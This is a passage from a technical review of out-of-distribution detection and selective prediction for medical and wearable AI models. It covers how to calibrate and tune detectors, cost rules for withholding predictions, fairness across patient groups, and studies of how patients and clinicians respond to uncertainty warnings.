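2. Sort the results and take the 96th smallest, because 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, which rounds up to 96. Call this value *q*.
3. For a new patient, return every subtype with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

If *q* is 0.7, a patient with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets one subtype. A patient with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both, and a pathologist has to decide. In a test on 89 patients, an ordinary network misclassified 14. The full system misclassified fewer than 4 but gave both subtypes for about 15. Some of the improvement came from a better network and from discarding uninformative parts of each slide.

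To test the OOD check, Zhang and colleagues added slides of normal tissue taken from near tumours, for which neither subtype is correct. With equal numbers of normal and cancer slides, coverage without the check was 47.7% instead of 95%. It rose to 93.1% when the check was set to catch 98% of the normal slides.

The fall to 47.7% is almost entirely due to the test mix, in which about half the slides were normal. If every normal slide counts as a failure, coverage can be only about half of 95%, or 47.5%. In a laboratory where 1% of slides were normal, coverage would be about 94% without any check. The check also rejected 13.1% of the cancer slides, so in every 1,000 slides, that laboratory would reject about 130 cancer slides to catch 10 normal ones.

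*TRUECAM* compensates for the OOD slides it misses with conformal risk control, which returns both subtypes more often until coverage over the whole mixture reaches 95%. In tests with different proportions of normal slides, coverage stayed close to the target. However, familiar patients also get both subtypes more often as a result. If 2% of accepted slides have no correct answer, coverage on the rest has to be about 97%, and if more than 5% have none, the target is impossible to reach. The adjustment is also calibrated on a mixture that contains OOD slides, so it may fail for kinds of slide that the mixture lacked.

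A developer who copies this design should also run the OOD check on the calibration patients and exclude those it rejects before computing *q*. Otherwise *q* is based on all calibration patients, while the system makes predictions only for patients who pass the check.

### Why tuning on known OOD examples promises too much

Zhang and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen to catch nearly all the OOD slides in a test may not do as well in use. The same applies to the choice of score. They compared two OOD scores on the normal slides and kept the better one for each model. With one network, a score based on the model's probabilities had an AUROC of 96.0%, compared with 91.0% for a score based on estimated uncertainty. With a foundation model called CONCH, the uncertainty score was better, at 99.3% compared with 85.4%. A developer can't make this comparison for a kind of slide that nobody has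 collected, and choosing the wrong score would sometimes make detection much worse.

The choice of examples used for tuning can change which detector looks best. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several image detectors on different OOD collections. The same detector's FPR95 varied considerably with the collection, enough to change the ranking. When they tuned on random noise, a common substitute for real OOD examples, the results depended on how strong the noise was.

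Their alternative uses only the training data. The developer retrains the network several times, leaving out a different random set of classes each time and treating the missing classes as OOD. The developer then chooses the detector hyperparameters that work best on average across these networks. This improved detectors with many hyperparameters but made little difference to those with few. It requires a lot of retraining, and it doesn't suit a model with only two labels, because removing one leaves nothing to distinguish. A health team could instead leave out one device or hospital at a time, which would also test the changes of setting that Lunardi and colleagues want included.

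Tuning on the test set is worse, because it favours settings that did well by chance. Suppose a team tries 20 settings that all truly detect 60% of cases of a new disease, and tests each on the same 25 recordings, one per patient. If the results varied independently, the best setting would usually appear to detect 76% or more. Results from the same patients vary together, so the overestimate would be smaller, but the bias would still be in the detector's favour. The ECG filters that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had thresholds chosen in this way.

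Some teams also train their detectors on examples of OOD data. Lunardi and colleagues let a detector that will be tested on near-OOD data train only on far-OOD examples, and vice versa, so it can't score well by memorising the test datasets. For a watch, the equivalent would be to tune the detector on data from loose straps and test it on data from new diseases.

A team can still use the OOD examples it has to compare scores and to show that a detector is useless for a known problem. But it should choose the threshold using in-distribution calibration data, and fix the threshold and every other setting before looking at the test results. If those results lead to a redesign, the team needs to test the new version on new people.

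### Reporting the results

If the test data contain 900 windows from loose watches and 100 showing a new disease, a detector that catches 88% of the loose-watch windows and 8% of the disease windows detects 80% overall. The team should therefore report a detection rate for each type of shift, and a false-flag rate for each device and each group of users. Large differences between groups also raise a question of fairness, discussed in the next section.

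Each rate should come with the number of people it is based on and a margin of error calculated over people, not windows. One way to get the margin is to draw a new list of test people at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and recalculate the rate using all of their windows. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the range. This doesn't work when every person gives the same result, as can happen with a rare disease. If a detector is tested on one recording from each of 10 patients and flags all 10, an exact calculation gives a 95% range of 69% to 100% for the true detection rate.

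It also helps to show how false flags are spread across people, for example by giving the rate for the typical user and for the worst-affected 5%. If the team had no recordings of an expected shift, it should list that shift as untested in the results, so that nobody assumes the detector can handle it.

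## Deciding when a warning should withhold the prediction

Users need to know whether a prediction is wrong, but an OOD score doesn't measure this directly. Lu and Ishwaran point out that a patient can be unusual only in variables that don't affect the prediction. Such a patient can still get a correct answer. Models also make mistakes on familiar data. Suppose a watch app gets 90 of 900 familiar readings and 35 of 100 OOD readings wrong. Even with a perfect OOD detector, withholding the predictions for all 100 OOD readings would lower the error rate only from 12.5% to 10%, and 65 of the withheld predictions would have been correct.

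Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty scores can wrongly mark inputs as unfamiliar when they are only hard to classify, and that feature scores can do the same when inputs are only far from the training data in feature space. They found that larger models and more training data did not fix either problem.

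### Selective prediction

Selective prediction means answering some inputs and declining the rest. It is measured by coverage, which here means the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Each figure is hard to interpret without the other. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* describes a test of a Withings watch that sorts ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other arrhythmias and noise. The watch's sensitivity to atrial fibrillation was 77.0% with all four categories included, and 96.3% among only the people whose result was normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation.

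*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing a prediction only if the input passes two separate thresholds, one for familiarity and one for likely correctness. In the paper's image tests, using an OOD score alongside confidence helped noticeably with far-OOD inputs but very little with near-OOD ones. Even these results somewhat overstate the benefit, because the paper's measures use the thresholds that work best on the test data, so adding a second score can't make the measured performance worse.

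They also count every accepted OOD input as an error. That makes sense for an unseen disease, but less sense for a new watch sensor, because most predictions may still be correct. A health team should count actual errors wherever a correct answer exists.

### Whether errors grow with distance

*Systematic Analysis of Distribution Shifts in Cross-Subject Glucose Prediction* (Beten, Lococco and colleagues, 2025) measured distance in a way that a deployed detector can't, though its results seem to show that error increases with distance. The study used data from 15 people who wore a wristband and a glucose sensor for 8 to 10 days. It trained a separate model on each of ten people, using wristband signals such as pulse, movement and skin temperature, and tested every model on the other five.

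The models did worse than always guessing the test person's own average glucose. Their typical error averaged between 1.17 and 1.51 times the standard deviation of that person's glucose, while guessing the average would have scored 1. Beten and colleagues don't report how well the models predicted new data from the person they were trained on, so we can't tell how much accuracy the models lost when applied to someone else.

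The paper measured distance with the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares two whole distributions. Its correlation with the typical error was 0.63 in the paper's table and 0.60 in its text. But the distributions were of glucose values, which the model is supposed to predict, so a watch without a glucose sensor couldn't compute this distance.

Some of the correlation would also arise almost regardless of the wristband data. Suppose a model learns little from the wristband and always predicts its training person's average. If the test person's average is 15 mg/dL away and their readings have a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL, the typical error is √(20² + 15²) = 25 mg/dL. The error grows with the gap between the two averages. Although the study is good evidence that people differ, it is weak evidence that an OOD score computed from wearable signals would predict errors.

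*Out-of-distribution Reject Option Method for Dataset Shift Problem* (Tosaki, Uchino and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test of the *ODROP* method mentioned earlier, using health-check records. Models were trained in the Japanese city of Hirosaki to predict who would develop a disease within a year, then used in Wakayama. When comparing someone in Wakayama who developed diabetes with someone who didn't, the model gave the first person a higher risk 80% of the time. This rose to 90% after a variational autoencoder rejected the least familiar 31.1% of records. The same detector brought no real gain for high blood pressure, where the move to Wakayama had lowered the model's performance by only about 2 points.

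Tosaki and colleagues found that, among people who later developed diabetes, those the detector rejected had lower HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months, than those it accepted. The detector was apparently rejecting future patients who lacked the usual warning sign. Rejecting them improves the model's score, but they still need another way to learn they are at risk. The 90% figure is also optimistic, because Tosaki and colleagues chose the rejection rate that gave the best result in Wakayama.

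The Dutch intensive-care study found an even weaker pattern, with its combined model performing about equally well across most of the range of OOD scores. A team therefore has to measure how the error rate varies with OOD score in its own product. The simplest way is to sort labelled test readings into bands by OOD score and record the error rate in each band.

### Testing a user's data as a whole

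Labels are scarce after release, so it would help to estimate accuracy without them. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, propose a test of whether a classifier's accuracy on a user's unlabelled data has fallen by more than a set margin. It works as follows:

1. On labelled data kept out of training, the developer computes 12 signals for each input, including confidence, energy and the gap between the two largest logits. A logistic regression learns to turn these into the probability that the prediction is right.
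2. The software averages this probability over a labelled test set and over the user's data. The averages, μ_test and μ_user, are estimates of accuracy.
3. The developer chooses a margin *m*, the largest acceptable fall in accuracy, and the software computes

*t* = (μ_user + *m* − μ_test) / √(*s*²_test/*n*_test + *s*²_user/*n*_user)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the probabilities in each set and *n* is the number of inputs. With large samples and a 5% error limit, the filter returns "suitable" if *t* is above about 1.64, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

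The test starts by assuming that accuracy has fallen too far, and the model passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the filter never declares a model unsuitable. Suppose the estimated accuracy is 85% on 1,000 test inputs and 84% on the user's, with an allowed drop of 3 points and standard deviations of 0.2. With 1,000 inputs from the user, *t* is 2.24 and the model passes. With only 100 and the same estimates, *t* is 0.95 and the result is inconclusive.

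In their main experiment, on satellite photographs, Pouget and colleagues set the margin to zero. The filter passed none of the roughly 8,400 cases in which accuracy was at least 3 percentage points lower on the user's data than on the test data, though it passed some with smaller drops. The experiment's nearly 29,000 cases are far from independent, because they combine 46 user datasets and three trained networks with different divisions of the test data.

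Pouget and colleagues tested their method on satellite photographs, cell images and online comments, but not on wearable data. Every set of satellite photographs had at least 666 images. Someone who records one ECG a day would need almost two years to collect as many. A watch that scores ten-second windows would collect 666 in under two hours, but the test assumes independent inputs, and windows from the same afternoon are not independent.

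The bigger weakness is that the logistic regression has to remain accurate on the user's data. If a shift makes the model confidently wrong, the estimated accuracy stays high and the filter still passes the model. Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from the user and correcting the margin. For example, the regression's estimate might be exact on the test set but 88% on the user's sample, where the true accuracy is 80%. The correction would then shrink a margin of 10 points to 2. They did not apply this correction in their experiments.

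The filter covers only classification and doesn't account for changes in how common each disease is. It also tests average accuracy, so Pouget and colleagues don't recommend it where every prediction matters. It could help a clinic decide whether to switch a model on, but not whether to show one patient's reading.

### Comparing the cost of silence with the cost of an error

For a single flagged reading, the decision depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong answer does. Let *p* be the error rate among flagged readings, *w* the cost of withholding one answer and *e* the cost of showing a wrong one. If a correct answer costs nothing, showing a flagged reading costs *pe* on average, and withholding it costs *w*. The system should therefore withhold when

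*p* > *w*/*e*

*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces the line of work that includes this rule back to Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1957. The rule depends only on the harm of an error relative to that of a withheld answer, so a team can decide how many withheld answers would be as bad as one wrong answer without putting a price on a missed diagnosis. If one wrong answer is as bad as five withheld ones, the break-even error rate is 20%.

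| Wrong answers among 100 flagged readings | Cost of showing all 100 | Cost of withholding all 100 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 175 | 100 | Withhold |
| 15 | 75 | 100 | Show |

In the second row, the detector may be correctly flagging readings that are unlike the training data, but the model still predicts well enough on them that withholding the prediction does more harm than good.

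Treating all flagged readings alike can waste the information in their OOD scores. Suppose 4 of the 15 errors are among the 80 readings with the lowest scores and the other 11 are among the 20 with the highest. With a penalty of 1 for each withheld prediction and 5 for each error shown, withholding only the predictions for those 20 readings adds 20 and removes 55. The total penalty is then 20 + 4 × 5 = 40, compared with 75 for showing every prediction.

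A team also needs enough labelled readings to estimate the error rate reliably. If it has checked only 20 flagged readings and found that the predictions for 7 were wrong, the estimated error rate is 35%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 59%, so it is still unclear whether to withhold the prediction.

Giving every error the same penalty ignores the difference between false reassurance, where a sick person gets a normal result, and a false alarm. Suppose 100 flagged ECGs produce 70 "normal" results, of which 7 are wrong, and 30 "atrial fibrillation" results, of which 12 are wrong. The penalty for withholding a prediction is still 1 per reading.

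| Cost of each error | "Normal" results | "Atrial fibrillation" results |
|---|---|---|
| False reassurance 20, false alarm 2 | Showing costs 140, withholding 70: withhold | Showing costs 24, withholding 30: show |
| False reassurance 3, false alarm 10 | Showing costs 21, withholding 70: show | Showing costs 120, withholding 30: withhold |

The first row might suit people with a high risk of stroke, for whom a missed diagnosis is dangerous and a false alarm means one more ECG. The second might suit young, healthy users who would go to an emergency department over a false alarm. The same detector and readings therefore lead to opposite decisions for the two groups. But if an app withholds only "normal" results, users who work out the pattern will know that "no result" means the model found nothing wrong, and they will be falsely reassured anyway.

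Withholding a prediction is less worthwhile if the reviewer also makes mistakes. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes both the cost of review and the expert's error rate. In the simple case here, if review costs *r*, an error costs *e* and the clinician is wrong on a share *h* of flagged readings, referral is worthwhile when the model's error rate *p* is greater than *r*/*e* + *h*. With a review cost of 1, an error cost of 5 and a clinician error rate of 10%, the break-even rate rises from 20% to 30%.

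Some systems learn when to hand a case to an expert, with penalties for wrong predictions and deferrals built into their training. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that slight changes to these penalties caused large differences in how many images such models deferred. Penalties applied after training are easier to adjust, since a clinic that disagrees with the ratio can change one number.

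### Choosing a response

A system that withholds a prediction can still offer the user something else. The choice depends on what made the reading unfamiliar and which alternatives are available.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | The cause is probably temporary, such as movement or a loose strap | Pointless repeats when the cause is lasting |
| Use a simpler model | The unfamiliar part of the data is one that the simpler model ignores | The simpler model may fail too |
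| Show the result with a warning | Errors are below the break-even rate, or silence would be dangerous | Users may ignore the warning |
| Send it to a clinician | A person can read the recording, and an error would be serious | Delay and cost |
| Give no result | The recording contains nothing to base an answer on | Users may take silence as good news |

Smartwatch ECGs provide the best evidence on repeating a measurement and referring the user to a clinician, because watches have long left some recordings unclassified. This can happen because of a poor signal, a fast or slow heart rate, or an ambiguous rhythm, so an unclassified result is not the same as an OOD flag, but it leaves the user without a result just as a withheld prediction does.

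Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, gave Apple Watches to patients having a procedure for atrial fibrillation. Patients recorded another ECG on the same day after 88.6% of unclassified results, and the repeat produced a rhythm classification on 69.2% of occasions. The paper's counts imply that the two percentages have different denominators, perhaps because several recordings fell on the same day. Repeating an unclassified recording is easy and often produces a classification, so it is a sensible first response.

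Advice to sit still and try again doesn't always address the cause of an inconclusive result. *Evaluation of the performance and reliability of a smartwatch* cites an analysis of such results in which 13% had poor-quality data, the only identified cause that this advice addresses. Another 20% had a slow heart rate, 8% had a fast one, and 59% had no identifiable cause.

Clinicians can interpret most ECGs that the watch leaves unclassified. Experts reviewed the first 1,093 ECGs that Ahluwalia's patients sent in. The watch had left 342 of them unclassified, and the experts found atrial fibrillation in 52% of these. It would have been a serious mistake to assume that an unclassified ECG was probably normal. Based on the paper's accuracy figures for the other recordings, more than a quarter of the ECGs showing atrial fibrillation were in the unclassified group. The 52% doesn't apply to every unclassified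 ECG, because patients chose which recordings to send and were less likely to send normal ones.

Two other sources support referral. In a study described in *Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning*, a watch-strap device could not read 57 of 169 recordings. Heart-rhythm specialists detected every case of atrial fibrillation in those 57, with a specificity of 80%. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* (Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 18 studies, reports a sensitivity of 86% for watch algorithms and 96% for trained readers, who had difficulty with only 3% of recordings. Referral works less well for data that no clinician is trained to read. A neurologist can't diagnose Parkinson's disease from an accelerometer trace, so referring a phone test means arranging an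 examination.

When the unfamiliarity comes from one sensor, a simpler model that doesn't use that sensor is worth trying. For example, if a new optical sensor makes a sleep tracker's pulse data unfamiliar, the app could fall back on a model that uses only movement. The team has to test that model on the flagged readings. Suppose the main model is wrong on 35 of 100 flagged readings and the simpler one on 18. With the earlier penalties of 5 for a wrong answer and 1 for a withheld one, the simpler model's total penalty is 90, compared with 175 for showing the main model's answers and 100 for withholding them.

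A fallback can also use more information instead of less. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, built one for *COMPOSER*, a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the risk score falls between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the patient's clinical notes for symptoms, and a calculator uses these to rank possible diagnoses. During six weeks in two emergency departments, the combined system detected 70.8% of sepsis cases, the same as *COMPOSER* alone, and false alarms fell from 0.034 to 0.0086 per patient-hour. The system searches the notes when the score is close to the alert threshold, not when the data are unfamiliar, so the benefit may not extend to OOD inputs.

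Showing the prediction with a warning avoids the drawbacks of withholding it, but prevents harm only if people act on the warning. The next section covers whether they do.

### A single flag and a run of flags

A single flagged recording probably has a temporary cause. If false flags were independent and occurred at a rate of 5%, chance alone would flag three recordings on three separate days for only 1 in 8,000 users. Three flags in a row therefore suggest a lasting cause, such as the person's body, their device, the way they wear it or an illness.

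Inconclusive watch results show how unevenly such problems are spread across people. In *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation*, 185 of 3,604 ECGs were inconclusive, or about 5%. The median participant's rate was 2.4%, but a quarter of participants had rates of 10.8% or more. These figures are rough because there were only 20 participants, but the overall rate of 5% describes few of them well.

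If the detector flags someone's readings two or three times, the app should stop asking for new recordings and check the device and its position. If both are fine, it should offer an alternative, such as a clinic test. The app should shorten this process for anyone with symptoms such as chest pain, so that adjusting the device doesn't delay their care.

The developer can also test whether the model works for this particular person. Suppose the user takes 20 reference measurements on separate days, such as cuff readings for a blood-pressure model, and the model's estimate is acceptably close to each one. Its error rate for that user is then probably below 14%, which is under the 20% break-even rate. The app could reasonably start showing the results but keep flagging readings that are unusual even for that user. If the model is wrong on half of the 20, the app should stop giving estimates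 and tell the user plainly, so they don't keep hoping for a better reading.

### When silence does harm

Withholding a prediction can do serious harm, and the amount of harm can vary. Suppose a watch raises 100 fall alerts from unfamiliar data, and 30 of them are for real falls. If we score the harm of a false alert as 2 and the harm of leaving someone on the floor as 50, showing all the alerts has a total harm of 140 and suppressing them all has a total of 1,500. Suppressing them is worse even though 70% of the alerts are false.

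Emergencies are also more likely than everyday life to produce unfamiliar data. Extreme heart rates, collapses and seizures are rare in training recordings, and a wheelchair user's fall may look nothing like the staged falls used to train a model. A detector that can cancel alerts may therefore cancel them when they matter most. For emergency functions, an OOD flag should trigger an extra check rather than cancel the alert. The watch could ask whether the wearer is all right and call for help if nobody answers.

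*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of giving a sepsis risk. It compares each patient with separate collections of septic and non-septic examples, which lets the developers control how often it rejects each group. In more than 6 million prediction windows from 515,720 patients, it rejected about 20% of windows from patients without sepsis and 8% from patients with it.

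Most septic patients had other windows that the model accepted. The median share of septic patients with every relevant window rejected was 1.1%. For those patients, the system's benefit depends on how staff respond to "indeterminate". Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low risk score. They suggest distinguishing the causes of indeterminate results, so that missing laboratory results, for example, would prompt staff to order the tests.

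The system seems to have helped patients overall. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) estimate that after two emergency departments introduced it, 9.5% of septic patients died, compared with an expected 11.4%, a relative fall of 17%. The study compared outcomes before and after the introduction, without randomisation, and found a significant fall at only one of the two hospitals. It measured the effect of the whole alert system, so it can't show whether withholding predictions helped or harmed anyone.

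A low withholding rate does not prove that a model is safe either. *READY or Not* (2026) points out, in a discussion of AI agents in business, that the rate does not measure what happens to the deferred cases. A health team should record whether each withheld reading led to a repeat, a review or no action, and how long any follow-up took.

### People missing from the training data

A detector will tend to flag people whose population is missing from the training data, so withholding flagged predictions denies them more of the service than other users. Children's ECGs are an example. According to *Wearable and Portable Electrocardiographic Devices as Modern Cardiac Telemetry Solutions in Pediatrics*, most smartwatch studies found that about 95% to 100% of children's traces were interpretable, but the automated classification was inconclusive for 23% to 38% of recordings.

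Withholding predictions can also widen the accuracy gap between groups while overall accuracy improves. Suppose a model makes wrong predictions for 90 of 900 readings from a majority group and 30 of 100 from a minority group. The system withholds 90 majority predictions, 60 of which are wrong, and 20 minority predictions, 6 of which are wrong. Among the predictions still shown, the overall error rate falls from 12% to about 6%, and the majority's falls from 10% to about 4%, but the minority's stays at 30%.

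| | Error rate before | Error rate after | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10% | 3.7% | 10% |
| Minority | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Everyone | 12% | 6.1% | 11% |

Withholding predictions can nearly halve the overall error rate while the minority group gets fewer answers, and those answers are no more accurate than before. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found this pattern in real models and warns that it is easy to miss because average accuracy usually rises. Withholding worked better in models that were already equally accurate for every group.

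The argument for withholding the prediction anyway is that a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. If the model is wrong on 35% of readings from people with darker skin, showing them its predictions for the sake of equal access gives them as many answers as other users get, but a much larger share of the errors. They may also have no way of knowing that it works worse for them, whereas withholding the prediction at least lets them know not to rely on the product.

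There are three serious objections to withholding predictions from a group. A developer who withholds them without measuring errors may deny the group a service that works well. Withholding can also hide a model's poor performance, because a model that never gives the group predictions has no recorded mistakes for it, and the developer then has less reason to improve the model. And people whom medical research has neglected may have less access to the alternatives. If withholding does 2 units of harm instead of 1 to someone who lives far from a clinic, the break-even error rate rises from 20% to 40%, and a developer following the rule would show them predictions that are wrong 35% of the time.

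That last result is arithmetically correct, but it should make a developer uneasy because acting on it would give the worst predictions to the people least able to check them. Paying for a home test or a remote consultation would reduce the harm from withholding a prediction, which seems better than accepting the errors.

Another possible remedy is to equalise the flag rates across groups. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust a trained classifier to meet chosen limits on both abstention and unfairness. The adjustment needs only unlabelled data, so it is practical for a developer with few labels. But equal rates are a poor goal in themselves, because a developer could reach them by withholding more good predictions from the majority, which helps nobody, or by showing the minority more predictions that are probably wrong.

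The developer should withhold predictions for a group when the measured error rate for that group is above the break-even rate, and show them when it is below. If nobody has measured the error rate, the developer has no good grounds for either choice and should treat the product as untested for that group. Withholding is then the safer temporary policy for most diagnoses, though not for emergency alerts.

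Before the people affected buy the product, the developer should tell them that it may not work for them, and should refund them if it doesn't. The error message should explain that the model lacks data from people like them, so that they don't blame their own technique, and should suggest another test that they can get. The developer should also publish withholding and error rates for each group, and set a date for collecting the missing data, because a temporary exclusion can otherwise easily last as long as the product does. Those who contribute data should give consent and be paid.

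## How patients and clinicians respond to warnings

Few studies have tested how people respond to a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Most of the evidence is about related messages, such as a low confidence score, a withheld prediction or an inconclusive ECG result. Much of it comes from surveys and written cases, where a wrong decision harms nobody.

### A score out of 100 for lay users

Park and colleagues ran an online study with 192 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The paper's counts of men and women add up to 222, so at least one figure is wrong. Participants saw simulated results from the skin, lung and Parkinson's models, each with a photograph, a sound clip or a graph of movement. Half of the 24 scenarios also showed a "Confidence Score", which is the OOD score rescaled so that 100 is most familiar. Participants rated how much they trusted each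 result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

The scale bends sharply at the detector's threshold. Let *m* be the lowest OOD score among familiar inputs and *t* the threshold that accepts 95% of them. As the paper describes it, the displayed score for an input with OOD score *s* appears to be

100 − 10(*s* − *m*)/(*t* − *m*) up to the threshold, and 90 − 90(*s* − *t*)/(*t* − *m*) above it,

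with negative values raised to 0. If *m* is 0 and *t* is 20, an OOD score of 10 appears as 95, a score of 20 as 90, a score of 30 as 45, and anything from 40 upwards as 0.

The table gives the effect of showing the score, on a measure where 0 means no effect and, by convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

| Results shown | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to decide |
|---|---|---|
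| All | 0.393 | 0.178 |
| High score | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Low score | 0.317 | 0.158 |
| Images | 0.436 | 0.225 |
| Audio | 0.384 | 0.173 |
| Motion | 0.361 | 0.133 |
| Positive diagnosis | 0.394 | 0.258 |
| Negative diagnosis | 0.393 | 0.100 |

High scores raised trust and low scores reduced it, but the effect on willingness to decide was less than half as large. Both effects were weaker for motion data than for images or audio, probably because a graph of acceleration means little to most people. This is discouraging for wearables, whose users often see only a graph or no raw data. The score also had little influence on decisions after a negative diagnosis, when a wrong diagnosis gives false reassurance.

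Participants then picked, from five examples of each data type, the ones they thought would score highly. Park and colleagues measured the overlap with the correct selection by dividing the number of examples in both selections by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.75 for images, 0.66 for audio and 0.64 for motion. The researchers interpret these results as learning, but they describe no test before participants saw the scores, so some participants may already have known that a face doesn't belong in a skin-lesion app.

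The participants also knew that the data weren't their own and that their answers had no consequences. The study measured how willing people were to act, but not whether the scores improved their decisions.

### Why "confidence" is the wrong name

Most people would take a confidence score of 95 to mean that the answer is probably right, but a model can give wrong answers on familiar inputs. Park and colleagues' lung model was 78.5% accurate on familiar recordings, so it would get about 215 in 1,000 wrong. Only about 50 of the 1,000 would score below 90, so at least 165 would get both a wrong answer and a "Confidence Score" of 90 or more.

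A model can be confidently wrong on data similar to its training data, as a skin-cancer experiment shows. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 lay people to judge 15 photographs of moles, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The photographs came from the same collection as the AI's training data, so an OOD detector would probably not have flagged them. The AI classified one cancer as benign with 94% confidence, although 86% of the participants had recognised it as cancer on their own.

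Calling the detector's score "confidence" also misleads when the score is low, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar input. "Similarity to the app's training data" is clumsier, but it describes what the detector measures. If a product also displays the model's confidence in its answer, the two figures need different names.

### Alerts for doctors

In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) asked doctors about a warning for unfamiliar inputs. Four radiologists and four other physicians each read 26 chest X-rays with a mock-up of an AI that looks for pneumonia. Some of the X-rays appeared to show children, who can be a problem for models trained on adults, and an alert sometimes flagged this. Other alerts flagged very high or very low confidence and cases where the AI had focused outside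 the lungs.

All four non-radiologists wanted the unfamiliar-input alert, but only one radiologist did. Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists rely more on the AI and so benefit more from knowing when to doubt it. Four of the eight participants said the alert made them disregard the AI's answer. One called it "more of a nuisance than anything", and another had to read it several times to understand it. A longer version with typical training images was mostly unhelpful. Of the six participants who said whether they would want the AI's answer when it was less reliable, two did not want it and four wanted it in at least some of these situations.

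In a second study, 33 radiologists each read nine X-rays with alerts and nine without. The study tested only the high- and low-confidence alerts, not the alert for unfamiliar inputs, so it provides no direct evidence about OOD warnings. The confidence alerts did not improve accuracy, but there was little room for improvement. Radensky and colleagues had kept only X-rays on which several experts agreed, and the radiologists were already right, on average, about seven of the eight X-rays with unusual confidence levels.

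Doctors can also accept a wrong prediction when they see a measure of uncertainty with it. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. The model was wrong on six images, and the experts agreed with it in 12 of their 30 responses to those images. Three of the six wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which may have encouraged the experts to agree. The study didn't include a comparison in which experts saw predictions without scores, so it can't show whether the scores made agreement more or less common.

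The experts then saw an explanation of each score, which highlighted the parts of the input that contributed most to the uncertainty. The method computes uncertainty from the reconstruction error of each part, giving more weight to the parts that influenced the prediction. For example, a part with an error of 0.2 and a weight of 0.9 contributes 0.18, more than the 0.06 from a part with an error of 0.6 and a weight of 0.1.

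After seeing the explanations, the experts tended to become more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect on wrong predictions with low uncertainty was mixed. Confidence rose in four responses, and each time the expert said the explanation matched their own reasons for doubt. An explanation that seems sensible can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing. The study included only five experts and nine images, so its results are only a reason to test explanations before adding them to a product.

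Physicians' trust in a model should fall when its output is wrong, so higher average trust is not clearly an improvement, though some studies treat it as a success in itself. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. Showing the AI's uncertainty raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and shortened each review from about 45 to 39 seconds. Faster reviews are useful only if physicians still catch the errors.

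### When the model withholds its prediction

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained that AI software always gives an answer and never reports that it doesn't have one. Withholding doubtful predictions would address that complaint, but it can also change how clinicians treat patients.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 American clinicians written cases based on real patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians decided on a treatment for each condition, first in three cases without AI and then in six with it. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw every AI prediction. The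 others saw "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead them.

The table covers only decisions where the AI's prediction was likely to mislead. About 11% of these predictions were correct, to imitate an imperfect detector.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
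| The prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Out of 100 needed treatments, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 when the AI withheld its prediction. This rise was statistically significant, but the overall difference in correct decisions, 62% against 55%, could be due to chance.

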